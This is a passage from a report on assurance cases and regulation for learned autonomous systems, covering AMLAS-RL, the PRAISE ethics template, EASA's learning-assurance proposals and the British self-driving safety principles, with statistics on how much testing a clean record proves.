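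The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The second requirement sets a limit for each mission, but the teams report only averages. An average of 15.5 time steps in unsafe zones could mean that the vehicle spent 62 there on a quarter of its missions, breaking the limit each time, and none on the rest. The developers' 60.2% success rate doesn't settle whether the vehicle meets the first requirement, since a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63% could plausibly have produced it. For the same reason, a rate of 57.6% over 250 missions doesn't firmly establish a failure. The PRISM result adds little independent support, because the team estimated the model's probabilities from another 5,000 simulated missions. It summarises the network's behaviour in those missions and proves nothing about the network itself.

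### Ethical claims in the same form

A vehicle could meet all three requirements and still treat people badly, for instance by filming them. Porter and colleagues, also from the York group, propose a template called PRAISE for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable as a whole. They count a use as acceptable if none of the people affected could reasonably reject it, so one person's refusal doesn't make it unacceptable unless the objection is reasonable.

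The template takes four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it does them no unjustified harm.
- Respect for autonomy: it doesn't unduly limit people's control over their lives.
- Justice: the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.

A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others, because nobody can assess the argument without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

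Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city centre. One of the hazards they list is that the taxis' cameras could invade pedestrians' privacy. For that hazard, the branch on non-maleficence runs as follows:

1. The service causes no unjustified harm to any group at risk.
2. This is true if the operator has managed each hazard for each group, including the hazard to pedestrians' privacy.
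3. The operator has assessed this hazard properly:
   - it has classified the kind of harm
   - it has evidence of how likely the harm is
   - it has determined how severe the harm would be.
4. The operator will keep the hazard under control, and monitor it, for as long as the service runs.

An operator could support the claim about likelihood by counting how often the cameras record identifiable faces. The claim about severity is much harder to support, because a count can't measure how much it matters to be recorded outside a clinic. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or economic exclusion, or what level of each is tolerable.

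The branch on autonomy includes the claim that the system must respond to features of the world that the people affected would endorse. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party. This claim is especially difficult to support for a learned policy. People can read written rules to see which features count, but for a neural network they would need a faithful explanation of its decisions, which the common methods can't guarantee.

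The argument about justice uses the results of these branches. The team first looks for groups that bear risks without benefits, such as human taxi drivers who lose work without compensation. It then checks that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a mixed group of specialists and affected people discusses the remaining trade-offs and adjusts the plan until everybody can endorse it. In the taxi example, residents might accept the service if the council publishes air-quality data and taxi drivers receive retraining.

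Ethical claims therefore fit the form of an assurance case, but part of the evidence is an agreement between people. Such an agreement is harder to reproduce than a vehicle test result, because a second group of residents might reach a different one from the same facts. A reviewer can still check who took part, what information they had and whether any group ended up worse off. Porter and colleagues had not yet applied the template to a real system.

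The two York methods can work together. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes a modular case with separate arguments about the ethics of using a system, the safety of the system as a whole and the safety of the model inside it. An AMLAS-RL argument could serve as the argument for the model's safety. The hospital would then need to show, in the ethical argument, that the model's requirements were the right ones.

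### Different evidence for different decisions

An assurance case also has to match its evidence to the kind of decision being made. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al., 2021) divides an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer controls movement from moment to moment. The rules layer applies known rules in normal situations. The principles layer takes over when the rules don't cover a situation or following them would do harm.

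| Layer | Example for an aircraft | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Proofs that the controls are stable, model checking of simplified physics, tests, and checks in service |
| Rules | Rules of the Air | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic analysis of the code, tests, and checks in service |
| Principles | Airmanship, a pilot's judgment in unexpected situations | Model checking of explicit ethical reasoning, some theorem proving, and monitors that watch for breaches of norms |

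The principles layer has the least evidence. Fisher's team knew of no proposals for testing it and considered the existing formal methods too immature for practical use. Benchmarks such as MoralityGym have since provided such tests, but only in toy worlds.

The team suggests basing a regulator's requirements initially on the licence a human would need for the same job. Simulations can assess physical skills. Assessors should test knowledge with scenarios that call for it, because software can memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. If the software contains explicit ethical reasoning, assessors can verify that reasoning. Otherwise, they should use scenarios to test its ethics too.

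Licences also leave out abilities that examiners take for granted. Examiners don't check that a pilot would notice the loss of a wing or would try to avoid a crash, but software has to be given both abilities. For the delivery robot, these abilities might include recognising that a person on the floor needs help.

A single learned policy doesn't divide neatly into these layers. Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE to avoid this flattening problem. A hospital could restore some of the separation by adding GRACE or another rule layer, such as Neufeld's supervisor. It could then use AMLAS-RL for the learned steering, a proof for the written rules, and PRAISE to argue that people have good reason to accept those rules.

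### Claims a reviewer could dispute

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching case about assuring explanations. It draws on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages air traffic in Britain. The project's researchers trained an RL agent in a simulator built with data from more than 20 million flights. The agent recommends heading and altitude changes that keep aircraft apart and close to their planned routes. It is still at the research stage, but the case describes a hypothetical trial in live airspace, where a human controller can accept, change or reject each recommendation.

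The top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable "to the degree necessary" for controllers, engineers and regulators to do their jobs. A reviewer could object that this sets no threshold. A controller may have only seconds to judge a recommendation that an engineer can study for a week. The claim would be easier to test if it specified, for instance, how often controllers must catch a bad recommendation after reading its explanation.

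One suggested strategy is to analyse how the parts of the reward, such as those for keeping aircraft apart and staying on route, shaped the agent's priorities. This could show that the agent learned what its designers rewarded. However, if they gave too little weight to a rare but dangerous situation, the agent would handle it badly every time, and an accurate explanation would not reveal the problem.

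Another strategy is to monitor the agent's confidence during the trial. The agent estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, and a sudden fall in this estimate could alert the controller. But the reward also covers route-keeping, so the estimate could fall because a safe detour takes an aircraft far off its route. It could also stay high in a dangerous situation the agent had not met in training. According to the teaching case, researchers would need to compare the signal with real outcomes before anyone relied on it.

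The argument also relies on a human controller as a safeguard. People who mostly watch an automated system tend to lose track of the situation, which makes it harder to step in. Explanations might keep a controller engaged, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic. A developer would need evidence from trials with real controllers, such as response times with and without explanations.

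The strategy based on governance is probably the weakest part of the case. It relies on clear responsibilities, reviews and the power to stop the trial to catch problems even where explanations are imperfect. That may be a good reason to allow the trial, but it doesn't show that the agent is explainable, which is the claim at the top of the case.

A careful reviewer would also ask to see the agent's qualification. The case describes the agent as having passed an assessment adapted from the training of human controllers. However, one of the case's discussion questions mentions only other types of agents taking the assessment, and leaves open whether an RL agent should take it.

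### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

The main objection to assurance cases is that a skilled developer could construct one for almost any conclusion. The developer usually wants approval and chooses the claims, the strategies and many of the tests. Even an honest developer can build a misleading case because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

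In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and the independent adviser did not correct them.

AMLAS-RL makes verification partly independent of development. The verification team writes its plan before the developers train the model and keeps it secret, so the developers can't fit the model to the tests. In the vehicle example, the verification team's 500 random missions looked much like the developers' 1,000. The team found a problem the developers had missed only when it looked for a weak spot by placing the vehicle near the obstacle. But Imrie and colleagues filled both roles themselves, so the example doesn't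 show how well a real verification team would do.

Powerful groups can dominate the discussion of what is fair. To counter this, Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable people and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the group focused on an outcome it could justify to everyone. They don't test whether this works, and an ethicist paid by the developer may be reluctant to recommend against deployment.

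Independent review doesn't help if the reviewers share the developers' assumptions. In the vehicle example, both teams compared an average with a limit that applied to each mission. The developers' collision rate is also wrong, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions. A reviewer with the raw results could settle both points by counting the collisions and the missions that went over 20 time steps.

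## What Europe's aviation regulator proposes to ask of learned systems

A developer usually chooses the claims in an assurance case, but a regulator can decide in advance which claims matter and what evidence it will accept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, has published such requirements for machine learning in concept papers since 2021. These papers show applicants what to expect but aren't binding. EASA proposed formal rules in November 2025. Most of this work concerns software that helps pilots and air traffic controllers, but the newest concept paper also covers RL and systems that operate without a person present.

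### Why tracing code to requirements doesn't work

Engineers who write conventional aviation software start from requirements, such as "if the landing gear is up below 500 feet, sound a warning", and record which lines of code implement each one. A reviewer can use these links to check that every requirement has been implemented and to find code that serves no requirement. The engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If the program has separate code for icy runways and no test involves ice, the coverage report shows that this code was never run.

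In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why neither check works for a trained network. A network's behaviour depends on weights that people can't interpret, so there is no line of code to link to a requirement. Every input exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage even if nobody has tested the network on ice.

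EASA (2026) made a similar point in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. It acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. EASA therefore proposes to examine the data and learning process too.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its substitute "learning assurance", the planned, systematic work that developers do to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on new inputs), and be robust against disturbances such as noise.

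Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They divide the requirements into smaller parts on the way down, build the software at the bottom, and test larger and larger parts on the way up. EASA adds a second V for managing the data, training the model and checking it, forming a W.

The Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace is a convenient example. It suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower calculation. Collins developed it as a trial case with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not with EASA, so the details below are illustrative. Under EASA's process, Collins would have to:

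1. State what the network must do and how well. For example, its advice must be acceptable in at least 99.5% of situations.
2. Define the ODD, such as the ranges of weight, altitude, temperature and wind in which the network is meant to work.
3. Collect accurate data that represents those conditions, with separate sets for training, validation and final tests.
4. Train the network, test it on data it has not seen, and estimate how much worse it could perform in service.
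5. Transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and show that this has not degraded its behaviour, since the computer may round numbers differently.
6. Test the complete function and monitor it in service.

The third step matters because a good test score can be misleading. Suppose the network gives bad advice in 20 of 10,000 tests, or 0.2%. For situations like those in the test, the true rate is probably between about 0.12% and 0.31%, well within the requirement. But if all 20 mistakes occur in the 500 tests that involve heavy aircraft in strong headwinds, the error rate in those conditions is 4%. An airline that meets those conditions on half its flights would get bad advice 2% of the time, ten times the rate in the test.

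According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that a draft industry standard based on learning assurance emphasises the development process over the network that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA wants evidence about that network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the ODD. The objection is reasonable, since careful developers can still produce a bad model. But EASA also asks for tests of the trained network and of the version installed in the aircraft, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

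### The ODD as a stand-in for traceability

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's newest concept paper, gives a second-hand account of how EASA proposes to make up for the missing links between code and requirements. EASA calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for traceability. Developers describe these conditions once for the whole system and again, in finer detail, for the AI component. They can then show that an output occurred under conditions they had prepared the network for, although they can't show which rule produced it.

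This is useful because engineers can program a system to act on it. If the ODD for the cruise-level function allows winds of up to 120 knots, the aircraft can withhold the advice when the wind is stronger. But the ODD doesn't fully replace tracing. If the network gives bad advice in a wind of 80 knots, an investigator can confirm that the wind was within the limits but can't trace the advice to a faulty rule.

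An ODD can also include situations that are missing from the training data. If the cruise-level network has five inputs and engineers divide each input's range into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations. With 50,000 training examples, at least half the combinations have no example, even if every band of every input is well represented. A solver like the one used on ACAS Xu could check the network's output across such gaps, but engineers would still have to specify the correct output. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques researchers are exploring for EASA's requirements.

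The ODD is a weaker substitute when the requirements are ethical. A hospital could restrict its delivery robot to wards without visitors, and a monitor could enforce the restriction, but this wouldn't show that the robot treated patients there acceptably.

### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
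| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | The AI assists a person, who makes the decisions |
| 2 | The AI can decide and act automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The evidence developers need also depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The cruise-level function is at AI Level 1 because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and Collins and the FAA put it at design assurance level D. A system that guides a pilot to the runway in fog could also be at AI Level 1. Its developers would need much stronger evidence, though, because a mistake could cause a crash.

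For now, EASA accepts learned components only where the design assurance level is C or lower, and only if developers trained them by supervised learning and finished before the system entered service. Developers can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. These restrictions come from the earlier concept papers, which set objectives for Level 1 and 2 systems. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposed rules would initially limit how critical an AI system could be, and would prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process.

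The newest concept paper would introduce an exception. According to the blog post, a system that demonstrably made operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one. The reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea has some merit, since excessive demands could keep a life-saving system out of aircraft. But developers would have to prove the benefit before the system had much service experience, and a lower assurance level would mean less evidence about new kinds of failure.

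Design assurance levels concern safety, so other harms, such as a loss of privacy, may not raise an application's level. According to the blog post, EASA would therefore require a full set of initial assessments, including one on ethics, for every application, whatever its level.

### A rulemaking proposal and an exploratory paper

EASA published its two most recent documents seven months apart, and they have different legal weight.

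| | NPA 2025-07 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Status | Formal proposal for new rules | Exploratory guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026 |
| AI levels | 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |
| Techniques | Data-driven AI, such as supervised learning | Adds RL and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge |

EASA describes this Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications are general and don't yet amend the rules for particular areas such as air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to amend those rules. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first NPA but not a second among the agency's recent publications,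 so the second had probably not appeared by then.

Issue 03 matters more for learned ethical policies because many of them use RL. EASA (2026) announced that the paper covers RL but did not say what developers would have to prove. The blog post doesn't report any requirements specific to RL, but according to the post, EASA would examine training scenarios as well as data to judge whether they are correct, complete and representative. An RL agent in a simulator learns from such scenarios. In September, EASA was still describing RL as an emerging technology for discussion.

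An RL agent learns from its rewards as well as its scenarios, so good scenarios wouldn't be enough. Even in a perfect simulation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone would learn to fly over the playground. A regulator would also need to examine the rewards, which AMLAS-RL requires developers to log, and check the trained policy against its duties.

The blog post also mentions gathering evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions. If the system only makes suggestions while a person stays in control, the data may not include situations that the policy's own actions would lead to. VIPER avoids this problem by letting its decision trees take control during training.

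### Oversight without a person present

At Level 3, a person may be far away or absent. The blog post describes two arrangements in Issue 03 for overseeing such systems. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, developers build an independent system that emulates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

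Remote oversight depends on the system detecting its own problems. If a delivery drone misclassifies a crowded playground as an empty field, it won't raise an alert, and its overseer won't know anything is wrong. The overseer also needs time to respond. If they take 20 seconds to understand an alert, a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 300 metres before anyone intervenes.

Delegated oversight solves the problem of delay, and the overseeing system could be a rule layer such as a shield or GRACE's Guard. But if both systems rely on the same camera, both may miss the children in the playground. The overseeing system would also need the ordinary human abilities that Fisher's team found missing from licence requirements, such as noticing an obvious emergency. If developers used another neural network to provide those abilities, they would need learning assurance for it too.

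In its September paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It advises regulators to ask who remains responsible for decisions under advanced automation, a question that neither oversight arrangement settles.

### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. The information needs the right level of detail and must arrive at the right time. EASA distinguishes two kinds:

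- Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.
- Development explainability is for the engineers and certifiers who examine the system, and for investigators after an accident.

A pilot advised to climb might want to know that climbing would save 200 kilograms of fuel and that the forecast winds are uncertain. An engineer would want to know how the network responds to each input, and might use a heatmap or extract approximate rules from the network. An investigator would need a record of the inputs and outputs, and EASA's guidance includes requirements for recording such data.

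The fuel figure could be accurate, helpful and a good justification for the climb without explaining how the network reached its recommendation, since separate software could have calculated it afterwards. Under EASA's definition, an explanation should describe how the system "produces its results", not just give a plausible reason for them. To enforce that, a certifier would have to test whether explanations were faithful, for instance by changing the wind forecast.

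Bezzecchi and colleagues say that when developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers, which would rule out much of what EASA allows at Level 2.

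The disagreement is about whether limits and safeguards can make up for a lack of understanding. They probably can for the cruise-level function, because the pilot can reject a bad altitude. The pilots' objection is much stronger for a system that chose where to crash-land.

### The ethics objectives

David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists the eight objectives of EASA's ethics assessment on a slide in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how testable each objective is.

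| Objective | Subject | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Carrying out an ethics-based assessment | Yes, but completing an assessment doesn't show that it is any good |
| ET-02 | Human attachment | Partly, through long studies of users |
| ET-03 | Privacy of personal data | Mostly, by checking what the system collects, stores and shares |
| ET-04 | Unfair bias | Yes, once somebody chooses the groups and the largest acceptable difference |
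| ET-05 | Societal impact | Not without a definition of what is acceptable |
| ET-06 | Environmental impact | Mostly, by measuring energy use and emissions |
| ET-07 | Gaps in staff competence | Yes, by examining staff on the new skills |
| ET-08 | Loss of existing skills | Yes, by testing the same staff over several years |

Testing alone can't establish whether a system meets the objective on bias. Suppose software that transcribes radio messages makes mistakes in 2% of messages from pilots with one accent and 6% from pilots with another. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the test included 1,000 messages from each group, but it easily could be if the test included only 100 from each. Even the larger test can't determine whether a difference of four percentage points is unfair. EASA or the applicant has to set a limit, which could reasonably be stricter for landing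 clearances than for routine messages.

Some of the proposed wording is harder to test. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* presents a requirement that a Level 2 system must pose "no risk" of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating its user. No test can show that a risk is zero. Even if none of 200 pilots became attached to a system, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The requirement would be testable if it set a maximum rate and defined attachment.

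For Level 2, the regulator also proposes to require that neither the system nor the way people use it has "socially unacceptable characteristics". Developers could survey people about this, but they would have to decide whom to ask and how many objections were too many. Under Porter and colleagues' test, which is whether any affected person could reasonably reject the system, developers must at least examine the reasons for an objection.

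Most of these objectives concern the effects of AI on its users and on society. None directly requires an applicant to say whether a system makes ethical choices, such as where an aircraft should make an emergency landing. The safety assessment would cover some of the harm such a choice could cause, and the objective on bias could apply if the system treated groups of people differently. But an applicant could satisfy every testable objective in the table without stating which people or property the aircraft would put at risk first.

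### What aviation professionals think

EASA also surveyed 231 aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025. Waller reports that about 80% were men, 62% were between 40 and 59, and most had more than ten years' experience. About 80% worked in technical areas of aviation and 20% for national authorities. Around three-quarters worked directly with AI-based systems.

The survey presented eight hypothetical cases. Some involved tools for specific tasks, such as monitoring pilots' physiological data, supporting a pilot who has to abandon a landing, or assigning crew members to flights. Others concerned broader issues, such as the loss of skills and who is responsible when people work with AI in a team. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and willingness to accept each case.

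The average of these ratings was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, according to EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. This doesn't necessarily mean they were hostile to AI, because each person could reject any of eight cases. If everyone had independently rejected each case 13% of the time, about two-thirds would still have rejected at least one.

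Support for regulation was much clearer. In the six cases for which Waller gives figures, the share who wanted regulation ranged from 80.5%, for assigning airlines to airport terminals, to 98.3%, for working in a team with AI. A smaller share, between 51.8% and 76.5%, wanted EASA itself to provide oversight.

Respondents gave 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI. About 30% concerned the system itself, 28% its negative effects on people and 11% the use of their data. Only 6% concerned a threat to aviation safety. An approval process that covered only accidents would therefore miss most of these professionals' objections.

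The survey helps identify concerns, but it can't show whether a particular system is acceptable. The cases were hypothetical, and the respondents were mostly senior professionals with an interest in their own jobs and data. Passengers and people who live under flight paths might answer differently. EASA plans a second survey, this time of the public.

### Has EASA approved a learned function?

Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency's framework would allow the certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first application could be systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

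There is no clear evidence that any of these approvals has happened. EASA's September 2026 paper describes its guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no approved learned function. One may still exist, since the paper isn't a list of certified products. Applicants also don't have to wait for the new rules, because EASA has been applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product.

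In the United States, the FAA approved an agreement on how Collins could show that the neural network in its cruise-level function met existing airworthiness requirements. The agreement settled what evidence Collins needed but did not approve the finished product. Approval of the function would set little precedent for an RL policy that makes ethical decisions by itself, because the function gives only low-risk advice and learned from data before entering service.

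## The standard of driving for self-driving cars in Great Britain

Britain plans to judge self-driving cars mainly by how they drive, whereas EASA proposes to examine both what a system does and how developers train it. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a minister decides whether a car drives safely and legally enough to travel without a human driver. The same test applies to a car that follows written rules and to one whose neural network learned to drive.

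### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the test if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

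The Secretary of State for Transport applies the test to particular locations and circumstances, which each authorisation must list. These are similar to an aviation system's operational design domain (ODD). A car could therefore pass for dry motorways but fail for city centres. A company must also take responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass.

A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. For offences, the test under the Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. A car that drives through a red light therefore commits an infraction whatever the cause, but an offence that requires proof of intention wouldn't count.

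This avoids the question of what a neural network intended. It also means a car can pass even if it does the right thing for the wrong reason, like the delivery robot that took the long route because of an error in its map.

### The careful and competent driver

The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the minister must write and both Houses of Parliament must approve. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those cars.

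The Department for Transport published a draft in its June consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would also allow a higher one. The department points out that this is already above the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Participants in the department's public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could measure how such people drive and compare a car's driving with theirs.

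The department reasons that if each car shows the behaviour of a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but not certain. Examiners can infer a lot from a short driving test because people who handle one junction well usually handle similar ones well. But a learned policy can handle one junction well and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person, and every car with the same software may then make the same mistake.

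### Testing the ten principles

Eight of the ten principles mostly describe ordinary good driving. The table lists ways an assessor could test each of them on a learned policy.

| Principle | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Write the rules in temporal logic and check recorded journeys against them | Some rules have exceptions that call for judgement |
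| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Measure braking and steering on a track, including on a sudden patch of ice | A track has few surprises |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Vary when a simulated child steps out from behind a van, and record when the car slows | Somebody must decide how early a careful driver would slow down |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Repeat a route in rain, fog and darkness, and compare speeds and distances | Simulated rain may affect the sensors differently from real rain |
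| 5. Behave predictably | Stop a video of the car and ask other road users what it will do next | People may need time to get used to the cars |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Stage sirens, roadblocks and hand signals from police officers | Officers improvise |
| 9. Stay within its design limits | Thicken the fog gradually and check that the car responds before it reaches its limit | The car has to recognise its limits |
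| 10. Take account of the territory | Check whether the data and human comparisons represent British roads and law-abiding, unimpaired drivers | Such data may be scarce |

Principle 10 comes closest to addressing where a car's behaviour came from. Its detailed wording concerns data used to judge whether a car is safe, and it isn't clear whether it also covers training data. This matters for a policy that learns from human drivers, because they sometimes speed and the policy could learn to do the same.

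### Safety for all road users

Principle 6 requires self-driving cars to improve road safety "for all". They should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. If a risk arises anyway, the car should seek to minimise the potential for harm.

The limit on risk to each group matters because average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 90 people in cars and 10 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars covering the same distance would injure 40 people in cars and 15 cyclists. Total injuries would fall by 45%, but injuries to cyclists would rise by half. A policy trained only to reduce total injuries could learn to drive this way.

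An assessor can test for this by counting injuries, or near misses in simulation, separately for each group. People could still disagree about what the wording requires. If injuries fell by 90% for people in cars and 10% for cyclists, no group's risk would have increased, so the cars would probably comply even though cyclists had benefited much less.

The duty to minimise harm is harder to test because the test needs a way to compare harms. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a 60% chance of a minor injury to each of its two occupants, or swerve, with a 5% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. Braking causes an average of 1.2 minor injuries, and swerving causes an average of 0.05 serious ones. Swerving does less harm on average only if a serious injury counts as less than 24 minor ones.

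The draft gives no such number. It also gives no priority to the cyclist, who didn't choose to ride in the car. An assessor could find out which option a learned policy takes, but couldn't tell from Principle 6 whether that option is right.

Principle 7 requires cars to interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. This includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. An assessor could run pairs of tests that differ only in who is crossing the road, such as an adult in one and a child or wheelchair user in the other, and compare how early the car slows and how much space it leaves.

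Consideration also covers conduct that injures nobody. A car that creeps forward while an older person is crossing frightens them into hurrying, even if it is certain to stop in time. Engineers could write a rule that the car must stay still until the person has reached the pavement, but, as with the hospital robot, they would have to think of each such case in advance.

### What people dispute

The department rejected numerical targets, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, that local collision records are not always reliable, and that collision figures become available only after the minister has authorised the car. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of authorisation, but they are weaker reasons not to use one for later monitoring, once the fleet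 is large enough.

techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the use of behaviours and the careful and competent standard. The trade association also wants further guidance, and wants assessors to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility would help with a car that crosses a line to avoid an accident, but it also makes it harder to predict which cars will pass.

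Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines that don't get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher one, and that going beyond a planned United Nations regulation could delay the benefits. The draft regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, say their firm asked for a duty to take active steps to minimise risk instead of a duty to "seek to" minimise it. They accept that this may be too ambitious for the first cars. They also consider "be considerate around" too weak, and want the principles to cover micromobility vehicles, which the Highway Code doesn't yet recognise.

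"Seek to" is an awkward phrase for a learned policy because it suggests an intention. A behavioural test would have to check whether the car chose the least risky action available. But a literal duty to minimise risk would also cause problems, since a car poses the least risk to others when it isn't driven at all. A workable rule would have to define how much delay is reasonable for a given reduction in risk, which is the kind of trade-off a reward function encodes.

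The draft also leaves out cyber resilience and explainability, which the department says other parts of the framework can handle better. techUK wants the government to publish a guide showing where each of these concerns is addressed. Leaving out explainability could matter after an accident. The Act lets the minister demand information to investigate "whether, how or why" a car committed an infraction, but the draft Statement doesn't require the car to be able to supply the reason.

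The UN regulation would fill part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system and an assurance case. British approval as a whole would then cover more than driving behaviour.

### Where the process stands

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the government press release *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). techUK reports that the department will analyse the responses before Parliament votes on a final version, and that a consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of wider deployment.

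The minister can't authorise any car under the Act until the Statement takes effect. Passengers in London have been able to book AI-driven taxis from Uber and Wayve since 3 September, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) notes that each has a safety driver ready to intervene. These taxis therefore don't travel autonomously in the Act's sense.

### How much a clean record proves

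The department's doubts about numerical targets rest on a simple piece of statistics. If a car has a probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n the answer is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, for example, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

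Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

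A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 11 billion miles.

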